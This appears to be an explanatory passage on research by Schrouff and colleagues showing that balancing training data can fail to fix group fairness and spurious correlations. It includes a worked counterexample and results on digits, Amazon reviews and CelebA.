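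Their simplest counterexample has a label $Y$ and an attribute $Z$ that are independent fair coin flips, so the data are already perfectly balanced. The model sees only $X$, which is 1 if either $Y$ or $Z$ is 1. Both are causes of $X$, and $X$ mixes them inseparably. Three of the four equally likely combinations give $X=1$, and two of those three have $Y=1$, so the best score is 2/3:

| Label $Y$ | Attribute $Z$ | Input $X$ | Best score | Prediction at a cut-off of 0.5 |
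|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Correct |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | Correct |

The average score is 2/3 when $Z=1$ and 1/3 when $Z=0$, which violates demographic parity. The false-positive rates are 100% and 0%, which violates equalised odds. Neither dropping nor weighting examples can help, because the groups are already equal and the input does not contain the missing information.

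Schrouff and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits with patches of coloured noise. When colour was a purely spurious attribute, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. When the colour depended on both label and attribute, as in the counterexample, a network trained on balanced data had 0% worst-group accuracy on test data where colour and label were unrelated. When a second spurious attribute remained unbalanced, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%.

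Balancing can also create a correlation. In a task using Amazon reviews, whether readers found a review helpful was influenced by both its text and a hidden factor linked to the attribute. Selecting reviews to make helpfulness independent of the attribute made the text depend on the attribute instead. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%, but it did not produce the best possible model for the task.

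Training on a balanced CelebA subset of 4,096 photographs gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 31.4% after ordinary training. This was still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Adding pretraining raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% and overall accuracy to 87.4%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from another attribute, which they had not balanced.

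They mostly used subsampling but expect similar results from other ways of balancing, so switching to loss weights is unlikely to fix such failures. Adding a penalty on differences between the attribute groups within each label markedly improved worst-group accuracy when the colour mixed label and attribute. With a second spurious attribute, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, so it is worth looking for other spurious attributes before using the penalty.
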